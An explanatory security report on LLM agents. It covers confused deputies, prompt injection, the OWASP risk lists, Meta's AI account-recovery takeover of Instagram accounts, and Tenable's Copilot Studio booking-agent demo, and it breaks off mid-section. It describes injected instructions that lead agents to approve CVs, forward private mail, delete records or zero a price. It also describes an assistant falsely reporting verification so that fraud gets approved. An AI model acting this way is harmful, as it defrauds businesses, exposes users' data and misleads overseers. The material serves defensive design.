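# Trust boundaries and business logic abuse in applications that let a language model take actions

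## How an application lets a language model act, and where trust is decided

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. That is all it can do on its own, but many companies now connect such models to their other software, so that the model's output can reset a password, change a booking, query a database or send money. A language model connected to tools in this way is called an agent.

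Agents bring two security problems that often occur in the same incident. First, an agent reads text from many parties, some of whom have no right to command it, and the application around it may fail to tell them apart. Second, a service has rules, such as who may get a refund and when, and people can sometimes get around them by using features that work as the company built them, which security engineers call business logic abuse. Both problems are older than language models, but the models cause more decisions to be made in ordinary prose, which programs have trouble checking.

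### One refund, from start to finish

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant with three tools, which look up an order, change a delivery address and issue a refund. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. A customer who bought an $80 kettle twelve days ago writes that it leaks and asks for her money back.

Her message goes first to ordinary code, which assembles one long text called the context. The context begins with the system prompt, the instructions that the shop's developers wrote in advance, such as the tone to take and perhaps a sentence about the 30 days. The code adds descriptions of the three tools, then the customer's message and whatever it has retrieved to go with it, such as her order history, a page from the help centre and the courier's note about the delivery. The model receives all of this as a single sequence.

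The model then produces text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case the refund tool, her order number and $80. No money has moved yet, because the tool call is only text.

Ordinary code now reads the tool call and runs it by contacting the shop's payment system and presenting a credential. The credential could be the customer's own, from her login, which gives access only to her orders. It could also belong to a service account, a login for a program rather than a person, often with broad rights. With a service account, the payment system receives a request from "the assistant", which may refund any order in the shop, and nothing in the request shows who typed the message unless the developers have added that information.

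The payment system returns a result, the code adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model may then write a reply or another tool call. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), treats this loop as typical of agents, which call a model repeatedly and use the output of earlier calls to steer later ones. The loop matters for security because each result adds text that an outsider may have written. If the order lookup returns a gift message from a stranger, the stranger's words are now in the same context as the shop's instructions.

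Many applications make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for joining models to tools and data. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port. A shop can expose its order system once, in a standard form, and connect it to any assistant that supports the protocol. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The protocol has since moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects (GitHub, *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*). MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. Draft text for the protocol recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the July 2026 version moves important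 security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. MCP standardizes the format of tool calls, but the shop still has to enforce the 30-day rule itself.

### Where a check can stand

The path from message to money has several places for a check, and a check can do different things at each.

| Place | What a check can do there | Where it falls short for the refund |
|---|---|---|
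| Before the message reaches the model | Confirm the customer's login; screen the text | A login leaves open which orders she may refund; a screen must recognise wordings it has never met |
| When code assembles the context | Leave out text the task does not need; mark outside text as data | Marking lowers the odds of trouble and guarantees nothing |
| Inside the model | Follow a sentence about 30 days in the system prompt | The outcome can vary with the rest of the conversation |
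| Between the tool call and its execution | Compare the purchase date with today's date, and the order's owner with the login | It covers only the rules that somebody has turned into code |
| At a staff member's desk | Approve or refuse the refund | The staff member may be relying on the agent's own summary |
| In the payment system | Refuse anything beyond the credential's rights | A service account's rights may cover every order |
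| Afterwards | Log each call; cap the number of refunds per hour | Some of the money has already gone |

A fixed check is a rule that ordinary code enforces between the tool call and its execution. Several proposed designs rely on fixed checks because they give the same result whatever text the model has read. The same rule can be written in the system prompt, and in a demonstration either version will refuse a refund requested on day 45, after the refund window has closed. But a user may be able to persuade the model to ignore the rule in the prompt.

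All these checks guard a trust boundary, a point in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and where something should check them. On a conventional shop website, the main boundary is easy to find. The customer's browser sends a form, and code on the shop's server checks the login, the order and the date before it does anything. With an agent, the customer's words cross the boundary once when they enter the context and again, transformed, when the application executes a tool call. The second crossing is easy to miss because the tool call comes from the shop's own model and looks like an internal request, even though the customer's words, and possibly the courier's, shaped it.

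For any action an agent takes, then, there are five things to ask:

1. Who is asking? Establishing this is authentication. The shop does it with a password or a code sent to a phone.
2. What may they do? Authorization is the decision whether that person may have this action done to this object. The customer may have her own kettle refunded, and not her neighbour's.
3. Whose words count as a request? The customer's do. The courier's note is information about a delivery, even if it happens to contain a sentence in the imperative.
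4. Which business rule applies? For the kettle it is the 30-day limit and the price she actually paid.
5. What enforces the answer? It might be a line of code, the rights of a credential, a member of staff, or a sentence in the system prompt and the hope that the model goes along with it.

An application can get any one of these questions right and still fail on the next. The shop may know who the customer is but never check that the order number in the tool call belongs to her. Authentication is hardest when the person asking has lost the usual proof of identity, as is normal in account recovery, and outsiders took over Instagram accounts through Meta's account-recovery assistant. Developers can easily leave the question of what enforces the answer until last, because an assistant with no real enforcement works properly as long as nobody tries to misuse it.

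### The confused deputy

The best-known account of a program misusing its own authority predates these applications. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recalls events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The statistics file was in the same system directory as the compiler, so the engineers gave the compiler special permission to write in that directory.

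The company also kept its billing records there. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Norm Hardy could find no faulty line of code to blame, and in the most useful part of the paper he explains the problems with the obvious repairs. Users had good reasons to send output outside their own directories, so the compiler could not simply refuse to write there. Refusing only the system directory was also a problem, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access might want output there. A ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would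 have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concluded that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the permission.

The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own permission over the directory, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party induces to use its own authority for that party.

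Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two. The general rules for opening files also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, a kind of key that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a key to her own output file, the compiler holds a separate key to the statistics file, and a file name alone cannot open anything. Hardy had a stake in that conclusion because he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem holds up regardless.

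The shop assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The customer supplies an order number, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the application runs the refund with a service account that may refund any order. If the number belongs to a neighbour's order, the credential and the order are both valid, so the payment system issues the refund. This can happen without anyone deceiving the model, and a better model would not reliably prevent it, because nothing links the order to the person asking.

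Unlike Hardy's compiler, which always treated a file name as a file name, an agent's next action depends on all the text in its context, including text from people who were never supposed to give it orders.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is direct when the outsider is the user, who types the text into the conversation. It is indirect when the text arrives in something else the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the courier's note, in which case the attacker may never use the application.

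In December 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article explains why this problem is hard to fix. In one example, a company's system instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the same text. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The developers thought of the CV as data, but nothing in the model ensures that it treats the CV only as data.

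Engineers who know web security tend to treat this as a form of SQL injection, and David C wrote to dissuade them. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page, careless code pastes it into a query, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The program sends the command and the user's value separately, so the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. This works because the database already distinguishes the instructions it carries out from the data it stores.

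A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Its context is a single sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text, and it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The shop's system prompt, the customer's complaint and the courier's note all go through the same computation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make injection less likely to succeed by training the model to prioritise instructions over text in the data that resembles them, marking outside text as data, or running a detector on incoming text. David C thinks some of these measures are worthwhile and cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder. But they all try to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Blocking known bad phrases is the weakest defence, because an attacker can keep rewording them.

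The argument is about guarantees and does not show that injection often succeeds against any particular model. David C also hedges his main point, writing of a "good chance" that no proper cure will come. A model that resists 9,999 attempts in 10,000 is probably safe enough for an $80 refund if one customer tries once. But an attacker can try many times, and one success may be enough, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection on every attempt. The same failure rate also becomes less acceptable as the tools become more powerful, and it is not tolerable when the model can use a company's bank account.

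David C wants engineers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's deputy can be fixed by changing how it holds its authority, though the change has drawbacks. In the NCSC's view, a model stays confusable, so a designer has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. The impact is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the shop, that means issuing any refund and changing any address that the service account can. David C therefore emphasizes safeguards outside the model, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

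The piece also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but severe. Once the assistant had read the courier's note, it could do only what a courier may do, so it could not issue refunds. An agent that regularly reads outsiders' text would have few powers left unless its builders separated the step that reads the text from the step that takes actions.

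SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few of them had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. David C fears the same will happen as companies build models into most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to fix the problem.

### Abuse with nothing injected

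Business logic is a service's own rules, such as who may get a refund, when, and how much. Business logic abuse is using features that work as built to get a result the owner did not intend. It does not require a language model, or even a mistake in the code.

Before the shop had an assistant, it offered a free mug with any order over $100. A customer could order $110 worth of towels, receive the mug, return the towels within 30 days for a full refund and keep the mug. The order page, gift offer and returns page would all work as their programmers intended, but the shop would lose a mug because nobody wrote a rule that the gift must be returned with the goods. If a coding flaw, such as an arithmetic error, made the returns page refund the $110 twice, a tester who compared the program with its specification would notice, and a programmer could find and correct the faulty line. The same tester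 would not notice the missing rule about the mug, because it is missing from the specification too.

With a model, the shop can state its rules in a prompt instead of enforcing them in code. The old returns page checked the 30-day limit by comparing two dates. In the assistant, the limit may be one sentence of the system prompt. Suppose the kettle's buyer writes on day 45. She has logged in, the order is hers and the amount is right. She says she spent most of the month in hospital and asks for an exception. The model writes a refund call, and the application runs it.

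No hostile text entered the context. The customer did not impersonate anyone or try to replace the shop's instructions, and she may well be telling the truth. The shop knew who she was, she had a right to act on that order, and her request was a proper one. The business rule failed because it was enforced only by a sentence in the model's instructions, and a sad story was enough to make the model depart from it. A model that miscounted the days might have given her the same refund without any story. OWASP counts harmful actions as the same weakness whether an attacker caused them or the model performed badly.

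A customer who lies about the purchase date falls somewhere on a scale between the hospital story and a direct prompt injection. For the shop, classifying these cases matters less than fixing the problem. A detector for injected instructions would correctly let the hospital story through. A date comparison in ordinary code would stop the honest customer, the liar and the miscounting model, but it would also stop an exception that a sensible manager would have made. A shop that moves a rule into code therefore has to decide in advance who may make exceptions, which it never had to do while experienced staff answered the phone.

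### The OWASP categories

Developers usually encounter these problems under OWASP's names for them. The closest to this report's subject is Excessive Agency, which OWASP defines as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, regardless of what made the model malfunction. It has three root causes, and the shop could have all three at once.

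Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. For example, the shop's agent needs to look up orders, but the developers install a ready-made extension that can also delete them. Excessive permissions means that the credential behind a tool allows more than the tool needs. A tool for reading data might connect to the database with write access, or a tool meant to serve a single customer might use an account with access to everyone's files. This is the same kind of extra permission that Hardy described. Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. Refunds need approval from the shop, because the customer receives the money and so the customer's confirmation is no safeguard.

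OWASP illustrates the remedies with an assistant that summarises a person's email. Its mail extension can send messages as well as read them, and an indirect injection in an incoming email leads the agent to forward private information to the attacker. The developer could choose an extension that only reads, connect with a credential that permits only reading, or make the user press "send" on every draft. Each remedy stops the attack at a different point, and none relies on the model to detect it. The first two apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its present task needs. OWASP also advises developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the tool calls rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed. Those systems should check every request against policy, which is called complete mediation. OWASP treats logs and rate limits as secondary measures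 for containing damage.

Older articles call Excessive Agency LLM06, its number on the 2025 list. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition based on thousands of recorded incidents, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection stayed first and the disclosure of sensitive information second.

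Prompt injection ranks first, but by raw incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but counts would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, or if the people recording incidents filed them by damage rather than cause. The ranking can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Excessive Agency's place is better supported. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on that entry.

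OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025. The names in the table come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post by the list's leaders. The descriptions draw mainly on *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of those leaders. The last column relates each entry to the five questions about the refund.

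| Entry | What it includes | Question it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Text in emails, documents or other agents' output that replaces the agent's goal with an outsider's | Whose words count |
| Tool Misuse | Harmful use of legitimate tools, including chains of individually permitted steps | Which rule applies |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Credentials that an agent inherits, stores or passes on beyond their purpose | What the asker may do |
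| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, models, prompts and MCP connections that an agent loads while running | Whose words count |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Unsafe code that an agent writes or runs because of crafted input | What enforces the answer |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in an agent's stored memory or reference material, which steers later sessions | Whose words count |
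| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged, altered or replayed messages between agents | Who is asking |
| Cascading Failures | One fault or false signal that spreads through linked agents | What enforces the answer |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident but misleading output that gets a person to approve something harmful | What enforces the answer |
| Rogue Agents | Agents that depart from their purpose, through compromise or through misalignment | None of the five directly |

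Some of the entries overlap. Sotiropoulos's example of Identity & Privilege Abuse is a coding assistant with a powerful credential for managing software repositories. The credential leaks during a handoff to a second agent that should have few rights. An outsider then sends the second agent a request, and the agent changes or deletes a private repository. Sotiropoulos calls this a confused deputy, the problem Hardy described. The entry on human trust is relevant to any plan to have a person approve actions. In its example, false information in an assistant's memory influences its check of the policy requirements. The assistant reports that it has verified them, so a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment.

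Neither list has an entry for business logic abuse. The nearest is Tool Misuse, where Sotiropoulos describes legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". In the example, a tool accepts plain-language requests to clear out old records. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them and sends the affected data outside, using only tools it was allowed to use. Least privilege does little against such a sequence if the agent needs each of those permissions for its ordinary work. Someone has to define "old" beforehand in a form that code can test.

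## Meta's account-recovery assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

A service also has to define account ownership in a form that code can test. In the spring of 2026, outsiders took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI-assisted recovery tool for a password reset and giving their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agrees with reporters and security specialists that this happened, but they disagree about whether the language model was at fault.

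### From launch to shutdown

Users had complained for years that they could not get help from Meta after losing an account. In March 2024 a group of 41 state attorneys general pressed the company to protect accounts better. According to NAAG, their national association, users who struggled to get help from Meta were turning to the attorneys general. Six months later a group of users sued, alleging in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Meta did nothing for people who lost accounts to hackers, because it had gutted its support team in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. The suit concerns earlier takeovers, but it helps explain why Meta wanted software that could do support work.

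Meta announced a test of such an assistant on Facebook in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). It also reported there that the success rate of recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms that year. Meta did not give the underlying rates, so a rise of that size could be from 30% to 39%, for example, or from 60% to 78%.

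On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) began a wide release of the Meta AI support assistant, which it designed to resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically answering in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords and change settings on Facebook, and Meta promised the same for Instagram later. Meta had also started offering it, in select cases in the US and Canada, to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram. This was riskier than the main launch because people who are locked out, unlike those already logged in, have given Meta no evidence that they own the account before the conversation starts.

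The takeovers began around 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). They became public on the last weekend of May. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, while instructions for the method spread on Telegram. Many of the other targets were short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers boasted that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

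Meta discovered the vulnerability on 31 May, switched the tool off the same day and cancelled outstanding reset links. On 5 June Amber Hannah, a Meta lawyer, wrote to state attorneys general. The Nebraska version of Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) calls the tool High Touch Support and describes it as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. A week later Meta wrote to the users. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026) attributes the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and does not mention AI.

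### What a recovery code can prove

A password reset lets someone into an account without the password, so the account is only as secure as the evidence the service accepts instead. Most services send a secret code or link to an email address that the owner provided when she opened the account or later while logged in. Anyone who can use the secret can presumably read that mailbox. This is good evidence of ownership because the owner chose the mailbox before anyone disputed the account, and an outsider would first have to break into her email.

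If the person requesting a reset also chooses the address that receives the code, the procedure shows only that people can read their own mail. Suppose 1,000 people request resets and ten of them are impostors. If the service sends codes to the addresses on file, perhaps 900 of the 990 owners still have access to their mailboxes and get through, and the impostors fail unless they have broken into a mailbox. If it sends codes to whatever address each person supplies, all 1,000 get through, and impostors are still 1% of the people who succeed. An impostor is then exactly as likely to pass as an owner (a likelihood ratio of one), so passing is no evidence of which of the two is asking. The share of impostors will also rise above 1% once they learn that they always pass.

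Sending a code to a new address is appropriate when a customer the service has already identified changes her contact details, because it confirms that the address works and contains no typing error. To the person typing in the code, and perhaps to a developer reusing the feature, this check looks just like a test of account ownership.

Meta correctly said in its letter to Nebraska that the system should have rejected the request when someone supplied an address that did not belong to the account. A fixed check comparing the supplied address with the one on file would have done this. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier (2026), *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, suggested a stricter design, in which the function that sends resets could reach only addresses already on file and the model would never have direct access to the secret. The tool call would then not need to contain an address, because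 the model would name the account and code would look up where to send the link.

However, a strict check also shuts out honest owners who have lost access to their old mailboxes. There were 90 of them in the example, and they are the people who most need a support service. Meta has to identify them by other evidence. In its December post, it mentioned devices the owner usually uses, familiar locations and an optional selfie video.

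A stranger would struggle to obtain a device that the owner has used for years. Location is much weaker evidence, because a well-known person's home town is often public and people can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, the hackers seem to have found that the chatbot relied on the account holder's location. A familiar location is a poor reason to grant a reset, although it is fair to refuse one when the request comes from somewhere unfamiliar.

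### Two descriptions of the failure

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a "separate code path" meant the system did not properly verify that the address in the request matched the one on the account. The system then sent a reset link to the stranger's address.

The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, drew on a video in which a hacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address to somebody else's account. In the press accounts, which describe the incident as it appeared on the screen, the chatbot agrees, a code goes to the new address, and the chatbot accepts the code as sufficient for a reset. TechCrunch verified that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

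These descriptions are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the process that turns a message into an action. The video shows what the requester typed and what came back, but it can't show what happened between the model's tool call and its execution, where Meta says the bug was. The simplest reading is that the model passed along the kind of request it was meant to handle, and the code that should have rejected the address didn't.

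Meta's version explains why the method worked on so many accounts with so little effort. If the hackers had needed to persuade the model, some attempts would probably have failed and the successful wordings would probably have become elaborate, but the reports describe a short, polite request. Meta's version also explains why the company could stop the resets by removing one piece of code. The press accounts explain how a stranger's address got into the system, which Meta passes over. Somebody at Meta had decided that a person who was not logged in could type an address into a conversation and that the software would act on it.

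Meta's version and the press version also differ on a detail that affects the repair. In Meta's version, the system sent a reset link to an address with no connection to the account. In the press version, the chatbot first added the address to the account. If the press version is literally correct, checking the address against those on file just before the reset would have found a match, because the stranger's address had already been added. The check has to use the addresses that were on file before the conversation began. Meta promised to check addresses against "existing account information" before any reset, which would be enough if "existing" means on file before the conversation.

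Neither version establishes whether the comparison once worked and then broke, or never worked for requests from this tool. An older recovery page might, for example, have done the comparison itself before calling the function that sends the link. A new tool that called the same function directly would have skipped the comparison. This would fit Meta's phrase about a separate code path, and old systems often become unsafe this way when a company connects something new to them, but Meta has not described the bug in that much detail.

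### The figures

Meta reported a total of 20,225 people to Maine. Its letter to Nebraska explained that the count included users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone), and whose accounts an unauthorized party had probably entered. Meta called the count an upper bound because some of the people who entered those accounts may have been the owners, using the tool as intended. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026), the first report on the Maine filing, instead presented the figure as a minimum, "at least" 20,225.

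A few days later, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported different numbers from internal Meta documents in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. According to the documents, roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, and hackers had breached 20,000 of them.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20,225 | People whose accounts an outsider may have entered after a reset; an upper bound | Meta's filing in Maine |
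| About 34,000 | Accounts that the incident "affected" | Internal documents, in Isaac and Tan |
| About 20,000 | Accounts that hackers breached | The same documents |
| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose usernames the hackers took over and changed | The same documents |
| 37 and 30 | Users in Nebraska and in Maine | Meta's filings in those states |

The two totals need not conflict. For the roughly 14,000 accounts that make up the difference, the hackers may have obtained a reset but failed to log in, for instance because the owner had two-factor authentication. This is a guess, since the newspaper did not report what "affected" meant in the documents.

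Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the hackers. Meta told Nebraska that the intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers also told their Telegram audience the method failed against accounts with a second factor. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. But CPO Magazine wrote that some victims believed the chatbot had bypassed the second factor, and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* stated the bypass as a fact. Some victims may have seen their password change and assumed that the intruder had got in. Meta and the hackers are the more reliable sources. However, Meta counted only accounts without a second factor, so if the hackers did get past it anywhere, those accounts are missing from the 20,225 and the figure is not an upper bound.

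The dates are just as uncertain. Meta told users that the takeovers happened between 17 April and 31 May. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reported that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, the month of the launch. A Malaysian newspaper's reprint of the New York Times story dates hackers' discovery of the bug to May in the text and to March in a photo caption. May is hard to reconcile with Meta's filing, unless the reporters meant one particular group of hackers. March is possible, because people may have known of the flaw for weeks before the first takeover that Meta could trace.

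It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). Android Authority reported that some developers claimed Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying functions exposed. Meta said in its letter that it had removed the vulnerable code from its live systems on 31 May.

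TechCrunch warned that nobody could be sure the same technique was used in all of these cases. Owners who lost an account on Saturday might have noticed only on Tuesday, and people selling stolen usernames may exaggerate what they can still do. The evidence for later takeovers by this method is therefore weak. But Stone's announcement of a fix on 1 June was misleading in another way, because Meta had only switched the tool off. Four days later, Meta was still promising to repair the address check before turning the tool back on, and it did not tell users that it had fixed the bug until 12 June.

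Stone also disputed that the hackers had used this method on the Obama White House account, the most famous victim. But Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the account, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

### Faulty code, an unreliable model or too much delegation

Meta attributes this to an ordinary software bug. "Some of our internal back-end checks failed in this instance," Stone told the New York Times, adding that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Meta had a commercial reason to defend its agents, because it had just introduced a product that lets other businesses use them for customer service. Still, it gave the same explanation in formal letters to state law officers, and the press reports do not contradict it.

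Schneier disagrees. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. Borecraft's *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords* (2026), a post on a small blog, classifies the incident as prompt injection against an agent with authority over identity, but only if the early reconstructions of the attack are right.

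The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly counted as prompt injection. His design advice was, "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!"

Willison is right about the term. A stranger falsely claimed to own an account and asked the recovery tool to recover it. Like the shop customer's hospital story, the request contained no injected instructions. The assistant was a confused deputy in the older sense, with power over accounts that the person asking did not own.

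The decisive fault was the code's failure to compare the address in the request with the address on file. If that comparison had worked, every one of these requests would have failed with the same model, whatever the hackers wrote. With the same faulty code, the requests would have looked ordinary even to a much better model, because owners who have lost a mailbox also ask for a reset to a new address. That model could have caught the fraud only if it had access to the address on file and compared the two. Schneier's claim that such tactics cannot be blocked as a class is too strong for this action, because one line of code would have blocked every wording.

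His argument is much stronger for owners who really have lost their mailboxes. No simple comparison can settle their cases, so someone has to weigh a device, a video and a story against each other. If Meta leaves that judgement to a model, people can try to persuade it with better stories, and repairing the address check will not prevent that.

The bug does not excuse Meta's decision to let an automated conversation with an unidentified person end in the transfer of an account, with apparently one effective check in between. When that check failed, nothing else stopped the resets for six weeks. Accounts with two-factor authentication had a second check, which seems to have worked because the login system enforced it separately from the recovery tool. A waiting period, or a warning to the old address with a chance to object, might have protected the others.

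### Would a human have done better?

People who answer support calls also give accounts to the wrong person. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers talk human staff into granting access, and that chatbots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. The Next Web asserted that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. That is too generous to human agents, since some insiders will take a bribe to hand over what they are supposed to protect. TechCrunch recalled that before this incident, thieves of short usernames tricked the owners, took over their phone numbers or bribed insiders at telecom companies.

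The missing comparison would have been dangerous with human staff too. An employee using the same faulty software could have entered a stranger's address, and the software would have sent the link. Some employees would have asked for proof first, out of training or suspicion, and a company can rely on such habits for years without writing them down. If it then replaces those employees with a language model, the checks are lost unless someone has built them into the software.

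The larger difference is volume. An employee can handle only so many calls in a day, and may mention to a colleague that people keep asking for resets to brand-new addresses. The recovery tool was always available and treated each conversation separately. Meta's upper bound averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 30 May, though many of the takeovers probably happened near the end, when the instructions were circulating. Either way, a daily count of resets to addresses new to the account could have alerted Meta well before the hackers made the method public.

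### After the shutdown

Meta changed less than a reader of its letters might expect. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, the company agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, called IG Forgot Password Chat. Other routes to the assistant stayed open, even though Meta had told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. The review might have found that those routes did the comparison properly, but Meta had announced it only five days before the newspaper story appeared on 10 June, and by then had already decided to keep the routes running.

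The state filings are Meta's own reports to regulators, so they contain no official finding about the cause or about whether Meta had taken reasonable care. The 2024 lawsuit cannot produce one for this incident either, because the plaintiffs filed it about eighteen months before the assistant launched. Their complaint about support closely resembles what users reported in 2026. People who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem, and CPO Magazine quoted a user who had spent six hours trying to reach one while Meta's support AI provided four broken links.

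It is uncertain whether High Touch Support has returned. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page that was still online after the incident, offers help to people who are locked out and has the same wording as in March about select cases in the US and Canada. The page also lists changing contact information and setting up two-factor authentication as things the assistant can do on Facebook, "coming soon to Instagram". If the assistant can one day change an owner's second factor during a recovery, two-factor protection will depend on the same kind of check that failed in April.

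## A travel-booking agent that let customers set the price

Meta intended its code to compare email addresses before a reset, but the travel-booking agent that the security company Tenable demonstrated in December 2025 had none of its most important rules in code. Tenable's researchers built the agent for an imaginary business and told it to verify customers' identities. They then got it to disclose other customers' card details and to change a price from $1,000 to $0.

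The researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code. The builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, writes instructions in plain English and picks tools from a menu. Any employee can do this, including people who have never had to think about database permissions.

### What the agent could do, and what it gave away

In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers filled a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists, with invented names and card numbers. They gave the agent three tools, to create, fetch and update reservations, and a price list for extras such as spa days. No staff took part in bookings. According to the company's press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, the agent had strict instructions to verify the customer's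 identity before sharing information or modifying a booking.

Copilot Studio offers one SharePoint tool that fetches a single record and another that fetches many. To protect privacy, the researchers picked the first, so that a customer would see only one reservation at a time. But Tenable says they could get several at once without any trickery. When they asked about several reservation numbers, the agent called the single-record tool once for each number and put all the results, including card details, in one reply.

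The tool worked as named on every call. Its fixed check limited each call to one record, but the business needed to limit whose records a customer could see. A customer who requested a single reservation belonging to a stranger would also have stayed within the limit.

The price changed for a similar reason. The researchers had included the update tool so customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but its permissions also covered the price field. When they injected an instruction to change the price, the agent set it to zero.

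Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called this a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* blamed broad permissions and how the agent interpreted instructions, rather than the platform's underlying code. Petri's explanation fits the evidence better, because SharePoint carried out valid requests from an account authorized to make them.

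### The same booking under two kinds of rule

Suppose reservation 24 is for three nights in March at $1,000 a night. The customer is allowed to change the dates, add a guest and see the price, but not change the price. The developer can let the agent edit the whole record, as Tenable's researchers did, or set its permissions field by field.

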